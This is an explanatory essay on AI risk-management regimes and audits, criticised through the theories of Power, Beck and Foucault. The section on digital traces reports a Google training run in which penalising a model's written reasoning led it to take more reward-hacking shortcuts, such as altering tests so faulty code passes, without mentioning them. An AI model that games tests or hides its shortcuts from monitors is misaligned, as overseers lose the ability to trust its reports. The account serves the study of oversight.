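# Audit, Risk Society and Governmentality Critiques of AI Risk Management

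## AI risk management and the three theories used to criticise it

AI risk management means identifying the harm an AI system could cause, estimating how likely and serious it is, reducing it, and watching for it once people use the system. An organisation's documented routine for doing this is its risk management system. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have written such routines into laws, standards and corporate policies. Published criticism of these routines draws on three bodies of theory older than today's AI industry: Michael Power's work on auditing, Ulrich Beck's theory of the risk society and Michel Foucault's lectures on government.

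An AI risk manager produces a file. Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications. Its risk manager keeps a risk register, a table in which each row lists something that could go wrong (such as the software ranking older applicants below equally qualified younger ones), its likelihood and severity, a countermeasure, and the person responsible for the risk. Engineers run tests, such as comparing how often the software shortlists applicants of different ages, and check the results against a limit the company chose beforehand. Countermeasures seldom remove a risk entirely, so someone has to judge whether the risk that remains, called the residual risk, is acceptable. A manager with authority to release the product then signs the file.

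The word "risk" has more than one meaning in such files. The EU AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The general risk standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it more widely, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Those objectives belong to the organisation, so a lawsuit or bad publicity can count as a risk alongside an injured customer. *AI's Risky Business* (Budish, 2021) distinguishes between AI risk as a quantity that experts calculate and AI risk as a judgement that experts, officials and affected people reach by argument. Nearly a third of the roughly 35 sets of AI principles that Budish reviewed made risk a central feature, and none explained adequately how to measure it under uncertainty. An entry of "likelihood 2, severity 4" can come from either calculation or discussion, and the entry itself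 does not show which.

### What the instruments require

The most detailed legal duty is Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as CV-sorting software, exam scoring and safety components in infrastructure. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider (broadly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) to document and maintain a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, include any risks found by monitoring after the sale, and adopt measures in response. It must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate, and give information and sometimes training to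 deployers, the organisations that use the system. It must also test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has already defined.

At the end of this sequence, the residual risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not specify who judges it. In practice the provider does, at least at first, because for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, the provider assesses its own conformity and no outside body has to inspect the system before sale. The Act also does not set a level of acceptable risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible". The legislators dropped those words, and lawyers now disagree about how far a provider may weigh the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI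 Act* links the phrase "acceptable residual risk" to ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard from industrial safety.

Article 9 does not yet bind anyone. It was to apply to the Annex III uses from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national supervisory arrangements. By October 2026, according to the updated edition of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for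 the Act, on quality management in the provider's organisation.

General-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and agents, come under separate articles of the AI Act, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must comply with these articles and can show that they do by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Experts including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drew up its safety chapter. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that providers may choose another method. The Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported the start of enforcement. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence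 of compliance, and European Parliament Research notes that only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of it.

A company that signs the safety chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework, which is a type of frontier safety framework. A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy that links dangerous model capabilities to tests and safeguards. The company works through a cycle for each model.

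- It identifies systemic risks, always including four that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.
- It analyses each risk through model evaluations, scenarios, estimates and monitoring.
- It compares the result with acceptance criteria that it has itself written and justified, including tiers of rising risk.
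- If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again.

Commitment 4, as worded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, ties this judgement to a decision on whether to continue developing, selling or using the model. The company must also forecast when it expects a model to pass the highest tier its models have reached so far, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. At least once a year, the company assesses whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is adequate. The Code of Practice thus already separates following the procedure from having a good one, but the company makes both assessments.

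The best-known instrument in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published it in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: "govern" covers policies and roles, "map" covers context and possible harms, "measure" covers testing and analysis, and "manage" covers priorities and responses. Organisations adopt it voluntarily, and NIST issues no certificate.

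Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023. Adoption is again voluntary. An organisation that adopts it sets an AI policy, assigns roles, assesses risks and effects on individuals and society, reviews its own performance and keeps improving. It also picks controls from an annex and explains in writing why it has left any out. An outside certifier can then audit the organisation in the full sense of the word, checking it against stated criteria and giving an opinion that others rely on. The certificate covers the management system, not the safety of any particular AI product.

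California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, which broadly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The fine for a violation can be up to $1 million.

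Both the Code and SB 53 build on commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. More companies joined later, but no law enforces the Seoul commitments. As of December 2026, the largest frontier developers have binding duties in California and the EU, while the maker of the hiring software has none under Article 9.

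### Three meanings of risk regulation

People use "risk regulation" for three different things. In the broadest sense, it is any government interference with an activity to limit its harmful side effects, such as a speed limit. "Risk-based regulation" usually means that a regulator allocates its attention, or a legislature scales its rules, according to how much danger each activity poses, as when an authority inspects abattoirs more often than bakeries. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, found no agreed definition of "risk-based regulation", traced its popularity to British worries about over-regulation in the 1990s, and noted that the risk in question is often a risk to the regulator's own objectives. The third meaning is management-based regulation, also called meta-regulation, in which the regulator requires firms to plan and run their own risk controls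 rather than prescribing the controls or the results itself.

The AI Act does all three at once. It aims to reduce harm, and it scales its rules across the four levels set out in the European Commission's *AI Act*: banned practices, high risk, limited risk and minimal risk. At the high-risk level, Article 9 makes the firm responsible for managing the risk itself. The other instruments combine the three differently.

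| Instrument | Risk it aims to reduce | How it scales by risk | What it leaves to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Covers only the high-risk level | The risk management system, including the first judgement of what is acceptable |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks from advanced models | Covers only models with systemic risk; more risk means more detailed documents | Acceptance criteria, risk tiers, the decision to proceed |
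| NIST framework | Harm to people, organisations and ecosystems | Users set their own priorities | Everything, including whether to use it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risks to the organisation's objectives, and effects on individuals and society | The organisation sets its own criteria | The management system and the choice of controls |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Thresholds for computing power and revenue | The content of the framework that the firm must then follow |
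| Seoul commitments | Severe risks from frontier models | Companies set their own thresholds | The framework and the promise to stop |

All six rely on the firm to manage itself, although only the laws can compel it to. This reliance is reasonable because a developer knows its model better than any official does, and a detailed rule about testing would soon be out of date. But it also means that the firm largely chooses the words and thresholds that others will use to judge it. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but has much less basis for acting if the developer wrote an undemanding one.

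Power, Beck and Foucault matter to AI policy mainly because of this shared reliance on companies to manage their own risks. Their arguments are weaker against a plain prohibition, such as the AI Act's ban on social scoring, because an official can look for the banned practice without first accepting the company's account of its risks.

### Power, Beck and Foucault

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, studied how auditing spread from company accounts into medicine, teaching and environmental protection from the early 1980s. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) argued that political demands for accountability drove this growth, that people expected more of audits than audits could deliver, and that auditors' values could damage the organisations they checked. Power also drew attention to the public role that internal control systems had acquired. An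 auditor who examines such a system checks how the organisation controls its work rather than the work itself. A reader of Power who was given the hiring company's file would ask whether the checker had looked at the software's decisions or the company's records of them, and what the company had rearranged so that anyone could check it.

Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) was a German sociologist whose *Risk Society* came out in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident. He studied hazards that industrial societies create for themselves, such as radiation and chemical pollution. Ordinary people cannot see these dangers and depend on experts and institutions to tell them whether they are exposed. Beck would ask of a risk document who decided what would count as a risk, and who will answer for harm that the document left out. These questions apply to Article 9, whose third paragraph limits risk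 management to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information. If age bias in hiring software comes mostly from how employers write their job advertisements, the provider can argue that it falls outside the risk file.

Michel Foucault (1926–1984), a French philosopher and historian, wrote about asylums, clinics and prisons before lecturing on governmentality at the Collège de France in the late 1970s. Foucault used the term for the ways of thinking and the techniques by which people guide the conduct of others, often without direct command. These techniques include statistics, norms, incentives and persuading people to supervise themselves. François Ewald, a former assistant of Foucault's, and other scholars later applied the approach to insurance and risk. They would ask what the file leads people to do and who ends up managing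 the danger. For example, the hiring company must warn its customers about the software's limits. A recruiter who receives the warning then has to manage part of the danger, although no official ordered this.

### The two claims

Critics have developed two claims from these questions. The substitution claim is that documented risk processes take the place of actual safety, because the company puts its effort into the documents and outsiders accept them as proof, while the danger remains. The responsibility claim is that these processes shift responsibility from people to procedure, so that when harm occurs, everyone involved can show that they followed the steps and nobody has to answer for the result. Power's work mostly supports the substitution claim and Beck's mostly supports the responsibility claim. Scholars who follow Foucault focus more on how the work of managing risk shifts from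 one party to another.

Either of the two claims can be true without the other. Suppose that the age test on the hiring software works and unfair rejections fall by half. An applicant whom the software still wrongly rejects complains to the employer, but the employer followed the vendor's instructions, the vendor met its threshold, and the certifier checked only the management system. Applicants as a group are safer, but this one can find nobody to hold to account. Now suppose that the test is worthless, but a named director vouched for it and loses their job when this is discovered. Paperwork replaced safety in that company, but someone was held to account.

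The claims therefore need different evidence. To test the substitution claim, a researcher would compare rates of harm before and after a firm adopts a risk management system, or between firms with and without one. To test the responsibility claim, the researcher would trace what happened after failures and record who paid, who resigned and whom the courts held liable. A fall in accidents would count against the substitution claim but would not bear on the responsibility claim. Stronger versions of either claim also need more evidence. One well-documented case can show that a file sometimes stands in for safety, but showing that it usually does requires figures from many firms.

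Defenders of the EU Code can answer the responsibility claim by pointing out that a procedure can name people. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of the Code's eighth commitment, describes four responsibilities that a provider must define and allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them must receive adequate staff, money, information and computing power. This is a serious answer to the view that procedure always dissolves personal duty. But the study interprets what providers should do, so it is not evidence of what they have done. "Responsibility" can mean having a task or answering for an outcome, and the Code allocates tasks inside the company. Other law largely determines whether the holder of "risk ownership" would ever answer to an injured outsider.

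The same ambiguity explains an apparent contradiction among the critics. Scholars who follow Foucault often argue that governments place responsibility on firms and individuals, which sounds like the opposite of the responsibility claim. By "responsibility" they mean the task of managing risk. A company can take on many such tasks and still be held accountable for less when something goes wrong.

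The literature applying these theories to AI is young. Its fullest applications concern the AI Act and online platforms, which the EU regulates through the Digital Services Act of 2022. That law requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" every year, mitigate them, and pay for an independent audit. Researchers on platforms can therefore already study reports and audits, at least in their published versions. Critics of Article 9 have had to work mostly from its wording, since no company is yet required to produce an Article 9 file. The findings on platforms apply to AI partly by analogy and partly through the law. Where an AI system forms part of a very large platform or search engine, the recitals to the EU's 2026 amendments make the platform's existing risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit the starting point for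 assessing the AI system.

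## Auditability: how AI systems are made checkable

Before an outsider can check a company's hiring software, the company must decide what counts as a decision, log each one, choose a measure of fairness and record who approved what. These preparations make the software auditable. Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that preparations like these change the thing being inspected. Some may make the software fairer, while others only make it easier to check.

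### Power's argument

Power's argument begins with activities that outsiders cannot easily observe. Shareholders cannot watch the managers who spend their money, so they ask for accounts and pay someone to check them. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates the modern form of this arrangement to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Auditing later spread to hospitals and schools, where good performance is harder to define than a correct balance.

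An auditor who cannot observe performance usually relies on second-order control, which means checking an organisation's system of control instead of the activity it controls. For example, the auditor asks whether the firm has a procedure for approving invoices and whether staff follow it. This is reasonable because rechecking every transaction is impractical, and a working approval procedure is evidence about the invoices that pass through it. The evidence is weaker when staff can satisfy the procedure without doing the underlying work well.

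Organisations respond to audits by producing the evidence auditors need. A university that used to rely on colleagues' judgement of a lecturer starts to collect course plans, minutes and student ratings, because an outsider can check those. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes Power's description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". The auditor and client have to decide what will count as evidence before the auditor can find any.

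The auditor then gives an opinion, and most people who rely on it never see the evidence. In Mökander's summary, Power treats the financial audit as a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort. What people think an audit establishes often differs from what the auditor has undertaken to establish, and this difference is called the expectation gap. For example, investors may read a clean opinion as a promise that nobody has committed fraud, when the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no serious misstatement.

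When a company collapses soon after an audit, politicians tend to call for stricter auditing. Power argues that this happens because there is no agreed measure of how well audits work. Investigators can therefore blame a careless auditor or a missing rule without asking whether auditing suited the problem, and the remedy is more checks.

Power has since revised parts of this account. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) takes up the criticisms that the book generalised from Britain, "sampled on the dependent variable", and offered no mechanism to explain why auditing persists. Sampling on the dependent variable means choosing cases because they show the effect being studied. If Power chose cases in which auditing had spread and caused trouble, those cases cannot show how often auditing goes well.

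*Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) addresses the missing mechanism. An audit trail is the chain of records that lets an auditor trace a figure in the accounts back to the original transaction. In Power's model, people who produce these records become disposed to keep producing them, which would explain why auditing keeps expanding even though many practitioners criticise it. Power adds that accounting and auditing do not inherently damage what an organisation values and "may be value-enhancing". On this later view, researchers have to find out case by case whether an audit trail improves the work.

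### From financial accounts to AI systems

The first part of Power's argument applies well to AI systems. A hiring tool may score more applicants in a week than a recruiter could review in a year, and an expert who inspects the numbers inside a large model usually cannot tell why it ranked one applicant above another.

But second-order control describes only some AI audits. Mökander distinguishes process-oriented audits, which examine how a company manages quality, from technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs for different inputs. A certifier who checks a company against ISO/IEC 42001 conducts a process-oriented audit and might never run the company's software. An auditor who submits matched CVs to the hiring tool and compares the scores is checking the activity itself. Power's objection to second-order control therefore applies much more strongly to management certificates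 than to direct tests.

Direct tests still need records, and AI companies have often kept poor ones. Verma and colleagues describe an industry in which developers juggle several projects and regard documenting their data and testing as slow and optional. The EU AI Act addresses this by requiring technical documentation and system logs for high-risk systems. The professions that Power studied, such as medicine and teaching, had their own ways of judging good work before auditors arrived, and feared that auditing would displace these methods. An AI developer that has never recorded where its training data came from, by contrast, may have no better practice for an audit to damage.

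The largest developers now produce long safety reports. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than ninety pages long and covers one family of models. For both cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, its contents page lists an overview, threat models, a capability assessment, elicitation (attempts to draw out the model's full ability), independent external testing and conclusions. Anyone can see that Google has written something under each heading, but judging whether the tests were demanding enough takes expertise and probably access to the model, so most readers have to rely on someone else's opinion.

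### New York City's bias audits

New York City has the longest record of compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent "bias audit" each year, publish a summary, and notify applicants.

The audit measures differences in outcomes between groups. If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex and racial group by dividing the number selected by the number who applied. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the tool gives scores, the auditor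 replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

US regulators treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so under this law an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 if it publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit also leaves out age and disability, so a tool that systematically ranked older applicants below younger ones could still produce excellent audit results.

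#### Few audits and many possible reasons

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to look for these documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants across 391 employers. Counting only the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York made little difference, leaving 14 reports and 12 notices.

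The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because a tool falls under Local Law 144 only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one will need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets the test, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

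Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues suspected that employers were withholding bad results. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding can make financial sense, since a low published ratio could help a federal regulator or an applicant's lawyer, and losing a discrimination case could cost far more than the city's fines. The interviews support the suspicion but do not prove it, because they are second-hand evidence about tools that the researchers could not test.

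Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits published by November 2024. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers do publish some unfavourable figures. The researchers were more concerned about missing data on applicants' race or sex, which affected 83% of the audits. In several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

They calculated how much the gaps could change the results. Suppose a group has *n* known members among the applicants, the tool selects *s* of them, and another *x* applicants have not stated their group. If all *x* belong to it, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*), if the tool selected none of them, and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if it selected them all. Adding 20 applicants of unknown sex to the earlier example puts the women's selection rate between 40/120 and 60/120. Their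 impact ratio could be anything from 0.67 to 1, compared with the reported 0.8.

Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 by this method. The method is deliberately extreme, because applicants with missing information will rarely all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%. Even that share is large enough that a published ratio just above 0.8 is not reassuring.

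Some audits had even less to do with the tool. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful result, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. Gerchick and colleagues found cases in which the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so such an audit will tend to produce good ratios however the software treats real applicants.

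#### What people took the audits to mean

The expectation gap appeared when the law took effect and news outlets reported that companies would have to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". One vendor announced that its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of bias, although the public audit did not state how many applicants were in each group. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

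"Audit-washing" is critics' term for presenting an audit as proof that a system is acceptable when the audit cannot support that conclusion. The vendor's announcement fits this description, whether or not the vendor understood how little the audit had measured. A published impact ratio is modest evidence, and its value depends on readers knowing what went into it.

#### An audit of the enforcers

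In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises the findings. The city agency that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's information line never reached the agency.

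By this stage, auditors had checked the software, employers had summarized the audits, one public body had checked the summaries, and another was reviewing that body's work. The agency under review promised written procedures, staff training and better handling of complaints, as one would expect from Power's theory. It also agreed to hold interviews and see demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. That commitment goes against the theory, because it would bring officials closer to the software instead of adding another review of documents.

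The advice to employers fit Power's argument better. DLA Piper recommended that they keep clear, organised records of their compliance and consider having outside lawyers review their existing bias audits under legal privilege, which can keep such a review confidential. An employer that followed this advice might find and correct real discrimination, or it might improve its records without changing the software.

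None of this shows whether the law has made hiring fairer. Wright and colleagues point out that the published audits are too few and too selective to show a trend in discrimination. One employer told them it had chosen not to use automated tools for its New York jobs because of the law. Applicants gain from that choice only if the people who replace the software are less biased, and no law requires employers to audit those people.

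### Who audits the platforms

Local Law 144 created work for specialist firms such as Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI. The yearly audits of very large platforms and search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act are much bigger jobs, because the auditor must assess whether the company has complied with all its obligations under the act.

In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) studied the legal texts and the audit industry's submissions to lawmakers to see who would get this work. They saw a clear opportunity for the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The detailed rules bar auditors with certain conflicts of interest, such as those that have sold the platform consultancy on the matters under audit. But the final version, unlike the draft, states that these rules should not exclude firms that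 audit the platform's financial accounts. In 2017 the Big Four worked for 497 of the 500 companies in the S&P 500. An accounting firm that earns large fees from a platform's financial audit may hesitate to publish a damaging opinion on the software that chooses what the platform's users see.

Specialist firms may still take part as subcontractors, for example to examine an algorithm that accountants do not understand. Terzis and colleagues worry that a subcontractor who hopes for more work will avoid unwelcome findings, or that the lead auditor will suppress them.

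Under the rules, the audited platform also proposes the benchmarks. An auditor who would have preferred other benchmarks can explain this in an opinion that is "positive with comments", so a weak benchmark need not lead to a negative opinion. Terzis and colleagues expect platforms and auditors to settle on shared benchmarks over successive audits, with little input from outsiders. The opinion as a whole offers only "reasonable assurance", the same limited promise that produces the expectation gap in financial auditing.

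Their argument concerns incentives and predates the first audit reports under the act. As safeguards, the act prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result and gives approved academic researchers separate access to platform data, so the paid auditor is not the only outsider who can see it.

Even so, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, classify the act's "independent" auditors as internal, because they have a contract with the company they examine. They reserve "external" for journalists, academics and campaign groups with no such contract, who can choose what to audit but struggle to obtain data. A later section covers experiments in older industries that tested how much it matters who pays the auditor.

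### Digital traces and a training run at Google

Power's 1997 argument was mostly about records that people create for inspectors. Software creates many records that no one intended for an audit, such as logs of what an employee clicked and when. Power (2022), in *Theorizing the economy of traces*, argues that the theory of the audit society needs restating for a world full of such data. Power (2026), in *Economy of Traces*, argues that as organisations get better at tracking behaviour, traditional forms of human oversight become more fragile.

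Power (2026), in *Auditability in the digital age*, applies the idea to auditors themselves. If a client's business runs on algorithms, its auditor has to use algorithms too, and the audit may become one more application attached to the client's systems, without an independent source of evidence. Power warns that, at the extreme, auditing becomes "algorithmically self-referential" and the human auditor merely looks after the models that produce the audit's conclusions. Power presents this as a provocation about where auditing could go. An AI developer would come close to this extreme if it used one of its own models to grade another model's safety tests and filed the grades as evidence, because the grades would not reveal a blind spot that both models shared.

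Measurements from a small training run at Google showed a digital record improving while the conduct behind it did not. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a good score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the test so that the faulty program passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

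Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% drop was in suspicious vocabulary, so it does not mean that the model took 61% fewer openly discussed shortcuts. As a rough estimate, if shortcuts rose by the same 26% as suspicious features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to about 80. Someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

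Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking in the other run. The run was small and was not used for any product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

As in a human organisation, the pressure falls on what gets recorded. If a company reprimands staff for every serious risk they enter in the register, they will soon enter fewer, because leaving a risk out is usually easier than fixing it. The company may still have just as many risks.

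The two cases also differ in important ways. An employee who leaves a risk out of the register normally knows that someone will read it. The model could have learned to omit certain words without any knowledge or intent, because omitting them avoided the penalty and training adjusts a model towards whatever does that. A register also describes work done elsewhere, whereas a model's written reasoning can be part of how it reaches an answer, so penalising the text may also change how the model reaches its answer. Google was both building and checking the model, so this was not an audit in the ordinary sense.

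Google could compare two training runs that differed in whether the penalty had access to the record, but an auditor cannot run a second copy of a company to see what its staff would have written if no audit were coming. The remedy is also simpler for Google, because it can choose not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Dragan and Popa give this case as an example of why it doesn't. A company can likewise promise not to punish staff for honest entries in a risk register, but it cannot promise that a court or regulator will treat those entries as leniently.

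### Can better audits answer the criticism?

Mökander accepts Power's description of financial audits as rituals that produce comfort, but thinks the same quality can be useful in AI. Nobody can remove every risk from an AI system, but regular audits with an open procedure can build trust between parties whose interests conflict. An employer, a software vendor and a trade union might never agree on what makes a hiring tool fair, but seeing the same figures every year, calculated in the same way, would at least give them a common basis for argument. A vendor that suddenly refused to take part would also attract attention.

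This defence is reasonable when people keep up the ritual, but New York's employers often did not. Gerchick and colleagues identified 25 audit reports from 2023 and could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some employers posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier figures. The defence also depends on the trust being deserved, and Mökander notes that safety audits can become a box-ticking exercise that gives people a false sense of security.

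A more technical reply holds that AI audits are shallow because auditors see too little. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs, so a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's internal workings, search for weaknesses far more efficiently, and train the model further to check for dangerous abilities that normal use does not reveal. "Outside-the-box" access adds surrounding material such as training data, code and the developer's own test results.

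Companies object that deeper access could leak valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work through a controlled remote connection or in a secure room, under legal duties like those that already bind auditors in other industries. Such controlled access would suit New York well, because most employers there rent their tools from vendors. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data or internal systems.

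Legislators could also fix several of the law's faults without new technology. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public repository of audits, a standard format, and a ban on overwriting old reports. Wright and colleagues would define the covered tools by their output, such as a score or ranking, so that employers could no longer escape the law by how they describe their use of the tools. They also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio. With these changes, a missing audit would usually mean a violation, and a bad result would have consequences.

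Access and clearer standards would answer the complaint that auditors examine the wrong things, but they would do less about the choice of benchmarks or who pays the auditor. Stronger consequences could make records even less reliable, since an employer has more reason to manipulate a figure if a bad result could stop it from using a tool. Google had complete access to its own model, and the penalty still made the model's written reasoning less informative. Its researchers found this out by comparing the reasoning with the solutions, which an auditor with access to only one of the two could not have done.

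A good audit also needs someone to act on it. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, campaigners, law firms and consultants, and found that only some led to outcomes such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new rule. Many of these auditors had no power to compel a response, so the finding may not apply to compulsory audits.

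Some of an audit's benefit may come before the auditor gives an opinion. Wright and colleagues think Local Law 144 is most likely to change the industry by making employers pause, measure what their tools do, and discuss whether they need them. Power's later work allows for this kind of benefit, which would not depend on job applicants finding or understanding the published report.

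## Decoupling: when risk documents and safety come apart

When an employer measures its hiring tool, applicants benefit only if someone acts on the result and the action works. Either step can fail even when the paperwork is in order. Sociologists of organisations call this gap between paperwork and results decoupling. The substitution claim depends on how decoupling arises and how well outsiders can detect it.

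### Two kinds of decoupling

Organisations often adopt committees, plans and procedures that have little effect on their daily work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) attributed this to outsiders' expectations. Once people regard a structure as the proper way to run an organisation, adopting it brings legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not it suits the work. In policy–practice decoupling, managers keep the structure for outsiders and let staff carry on much as before. This would be happening at the hiring company if its risk file required an age test before every software update, but its engineers released updates weekly and ran the test twice a year.

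Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that organisations face growing pressure to do what their policies state. They drew attention to a different gap, called means–ends decoupling, between what an organisation does and what it is trying to achieve. In this case, the engineers run the age test before every update, as the file requires. But the test uses CVs that give a date of birth, while real applicants leave it out and the software infers their age from the year they graduated. The company therefore does everything it promised without improving outcomes for older applicants.

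An inspector can find policy–practice decoupling by comparing the file with the test logs, but finding means–ends decoupling requires measuring the harm. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) makes this point about corporate social responsibility, where researchers have to study how companies' programmes affect society and the environment as well as whether companies carry them out. Reducing one kind of decoupling can also worsen the other. If a regulator fined the hiring company for every departure from its file, the engineers would run the age test as documented but hesitate to replace it with a better one.

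Neither gap requires bad faith, though some decoupling is fraud, meaning that someone is knowingly deceived. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination from the centre, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Decoupling also differs from honest error. An engineer who types the wrong threshold will normally correct it once a colleague notices, but a decoupled procedure can last for years because the organisation gets the approval it wants despite the gap.

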